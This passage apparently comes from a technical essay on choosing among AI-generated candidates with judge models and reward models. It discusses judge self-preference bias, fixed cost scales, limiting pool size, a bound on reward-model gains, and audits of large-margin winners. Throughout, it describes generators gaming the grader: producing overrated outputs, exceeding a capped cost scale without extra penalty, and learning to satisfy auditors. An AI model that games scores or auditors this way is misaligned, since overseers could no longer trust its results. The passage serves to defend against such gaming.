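This bias can change the winner even when one generator supplies every candidate. The judges that Pombal and colleagues tested wrongly passed failures, so the bonus goes to the bad candidates and narrows the gap between their scores and those of the good ones. A bonus that was the same for all candidates would cancel out.

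Using a different model as the judge can reduce accuracy, because the generator's own model may be the best judge available. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the programming test, at 97% overall, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that uses GPT-5 as its generator might still choose a slightly less accurate judge that is more likely to detect GPT-5's mistakes.

The argument for separation also applies to choosing weights, but the direct evidence goes against it. In the experiments by Ramesh and Huang, generators that chose their own weights did better than a separate model on three of the four sets of programs in CWEval, by at most about one and a half tasks out of 25. On the fourth set, the generator did worse, but it mostly failed to choose weights, so the system used equal ones. Different weights rarely changed the winner in that study, so a biased choice could have done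 little damage. Training also hadn't rewarded the generators for choosing weights that favoured their own candidates.

### Fixed scales and fewer candidates

Fixed scales stop an added candidate from changing how much fit a dollar is worth. Komarla and Szymanski instead take the ends of each scale from the models they are comparing. That is less risky when the team chooses the models, but would be unwise if a generator supplied the options.

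A fixed scale doesn't distinguish between values beyond its ends. If the cost scale stops at $5 and anything higher counts as 1, a candidate that costs $50 gets the same penalty as one that costs $5. A generator that has already passed the limit can therefore spend more without increasing the penalty. A hard check that rejects candidates outside the scale solves this.

Drawing fewer candidates makes it less likely that the pool contains one with a huge error. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide when to limit the number of candidates and the other half to test the result. Compared with always drawing 32 candidates, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations where high scores were misleading. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. A limit is therefore useful mainly where a test has shown that high scores are misleading,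 and such a test requires candidates with known outcomes.

How many candidates a reward model can usefully rank also depends on how much data trained it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in quality from using a reward model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far selection moves the output from what the generator usually produces, and for best-of-N it is at most log N. Once the data term is the smaller of the two terms, adding candidates can't raise the limit.

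More preference data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data term's limit by about 38%. The formula's general shape closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model stood in for people. A team with little preference data should therefore be cautious about large pools.

A smaller pool gives no protection from a generator that has learned to produce overrated outputs, since even a single candidate may be one.

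### Auditing clear winners

Random audits of accepted cases also address the margin rule's main weakness, because without them a candidate that misleads the score badly enough never reaches a reviewer.

A random sample can easily miss rare exploits, so the team can also audit cases with unusually large margins. If true quality rarely differs by more than 0.2 within a pool, a lead of 0.5 is suspicious. These cases need separate statistics because including them would distort the estimate of the overall error rate.

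Apparent fit can also mislead auditors. An auditor who skims a long, confident answer may rate it highly for the same reason the judge did. Auditors should therefore run the code or check the sources, even though they will cover fewer cases.

A team could use audit results in training to discourage gaming, but the penalty would have to be very large. Suppose an exploiting candidate earns a reward of 1 each time the system accepts it, people audit 1% of accepted cases, and they catch 80% of the exploits they see. The penalty must exceed 1/(0.01 × 0.8) = 125 to outweigh the reward on average. Such a large and infrequent penalty would make training erratic. Training on audit results would also make the auditors part of the grader, so the generator could learn to satisfy them as well. The team would then need separate audits that it never uses for training.
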